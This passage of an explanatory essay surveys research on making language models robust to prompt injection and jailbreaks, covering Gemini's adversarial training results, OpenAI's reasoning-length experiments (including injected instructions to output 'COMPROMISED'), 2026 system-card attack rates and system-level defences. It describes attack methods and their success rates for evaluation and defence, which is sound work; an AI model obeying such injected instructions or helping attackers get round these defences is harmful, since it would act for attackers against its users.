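| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% (in percentage points). The training nearly eliminated the random-looking attacks, but an attacker would use the most effective of the three methods. The highest success rate among them fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar, a tool the training hadn't covered.

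Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. Shi and colleagues used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, including some with tools that the training hadn't covered. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. Adaptive retests in 2025 broke many published defences for language models, much as earlier retests had done for image classifiers.

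Adapting the attack to the defended model isn't always enough either. The team tried all three methods against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defence gave the search misleading feedback without removing the weakness, as masked gradients do. An evaluator therefore needs to run both attacks and report the result of the stronger one.

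The most effective addition was a warning to the model not to reveal private information, placed after the outside material. In the calendar scenario, it cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With both the warning and the adversarial training, the rate was 6.2%, so the warning reduced the attack's success far more than the training did. But users sometimes want an agent to share their private information, and the warning would interfere with that. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and might fail against longer attacks.

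They found no noticeable loss of ordinary ability from the training, whereas robust image classifiers typically lose accuracy on clean images. Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models on a public chatbot leaderboard. There could still be a small loss, because the leaderboard compares Gemini with other models rather than with the same model trained without attacks. Greater ability alone didn't make models secure. Gemini had become much more capable since early 2024 without a similar gain in robustness, and models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

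### Does longer reasoning help?

OpenAI tried an approach that doesn't require anyone to foresee the attack: letting its reasoning models write out more intermediate steps before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra computation made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. The researchers didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them what to expect.

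Most of the tasks had one clearly correct answer. In one group, the prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker used that passage to try to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another task, the model had to answer a question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though stronger attacks took more reasoning to resist.

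Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. The team then tested the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
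| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest reasoning level took about twice as many attempts to beat as the lowest, but the middle three were about the same. Prompts from other levels worked almost equally well on the top three. Each level had only 20 successful prompts, so small differences are weak evidence. People could still break the rules at every level, so longer reasoning slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

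More reasoning didn't help when it was unclear what the model should refuse. An automated attacker could reword a harmful request until it looked innocent, and it soon got a useful answer however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grader, which marked some answers as harmful although OpenAI's rules allowed them. If they are right, the test can't show whether the model was robust, which is the kind of problem Rando and colleagues describe.

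There were other exceptions. A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted. Attackers could also make o1-mini easier to fool by inducing it to reason less. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

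In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but consistently makes them less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate steps. This may be because each step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63%.

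### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table shows Anthropic's results for four versions of its Claude model. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The rest come from a passage of the Opus 5 card in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

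| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | operating a computer through its screen, no outside safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Only the last two rows are clearly comparable, and they show a large improvement between two models released within months of each other. The same test gave 16.5% after 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic itself published this comparison in July 2026, so it doesn't include OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

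The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 63% over 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 99%. The difference suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others, and that repeated attempts in a hard one gain little. A buyer therefore can't use the single-attempt rate to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker, and has to ask for the rate at a realistic number of attempts.

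Safeguards outside the model cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6's computer use after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still too high. These attacks succeeded even with extended reasoning switched on. The type of task made a much bigger difference than the safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without outside safeguards.

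Anthropic reports no successful attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they would concentrate on whatever scenario the testers had missed.

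OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI trained Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red's tests to measure the result, so the figure may be too favourable. It is also an average per query and doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. By contrast, OpenAI's jailbreak tests count the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series, and they include attackers that played no part in its training.

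The 0.21% for Astra and the 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different attacks, so they don't show that the two models are equally robust. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found differences that made quick comparisons unreliable. Results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content.

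These figures weaken the claim that the field is making no progress. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate fell after 15 attempts as well as after one, so resistance to persistent attackers also improved. But at a rate of 0.2%, someone who sent one malicious email to each of a million agents would still succeed about 2,000 times. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

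### Small changes to pictures

Many language models now accept images, which brings back the original problem of small perturbations. Pixels can change by small amounts, so an attacker with the model's parameters can again use gradients to find a perturbation, and a photograph still has a correct label.

Zaremba and colleagues included one such test, using photographs that other researchers had altered in 2023 to mislead Google's chatbot Bard. The alterations had a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and had also misled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. A version of o1 with image input labelled the altered photographs more accurately when it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy on the unaltered photographs also improved, so part of the gain came from better recognition in general.

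This transfer attack used a fixed set of images that nobody had adapted to o1. It is therefore closer to DeepMind's test with old attacks than to AutoAttack, and probably makes the model look more robust than it is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports that suspicion, reporting that the benefit of longer reasoning fades when attackers have gradients or can use images as well as text.

The same paper proposes recovering the benefit through adversarial training or a small amount of further training on attacked data. It hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so either kind of training should make later reasoning more effective. In its experiments, reasoning consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust. If this holds for other models, adversarial training on images would still be useful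 as preparation for reasoning, though not as a complete defence.

### Which methods still work

Testing a defence with attacks designed for it matters at least as much for language models as for image classifiers, but it takes more human effort. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on text often fail even with no limit and no defence. Evaluators therefore can't rely on one of their best checks, that an attack with no limit should always succeed. A low success rate may only mean that the search was poor, so skilled people need to try attacking the model as well.

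A stated threat model is also still useful, although it can't be a single number like 8/255. DeepMind's threat model specifies which text the attacker writes, what the attacker knows and which action counts as a success. It would be more useful if it also specified the number of attempts.

Robustness certificates for a fixed perturbation budget don't carry over usefully to language models. One reason is size, since verifiers already struggle with image networks of fewer than 80,000 parameters. But even a perfect verifier would need a sensible budget. The number of altered words is a poor measure of what an attacker has done, because removing "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. A proof that no two-word change affects the model's answer also wouldn't protect against an attacker who writes the whole email.

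The software around the model can provide a firmer guarantee. Shi and colleagues point to CaMeL, a 2025 design that treats the language model as an untrusted component and tries to block prompt injections at the system level. In the simplest case, an agent that reads outside email but has no means of sending anything cannot be made to send out a passport number, whatever the email says. That agent also cannot reply to email, so the developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for the guarantee.
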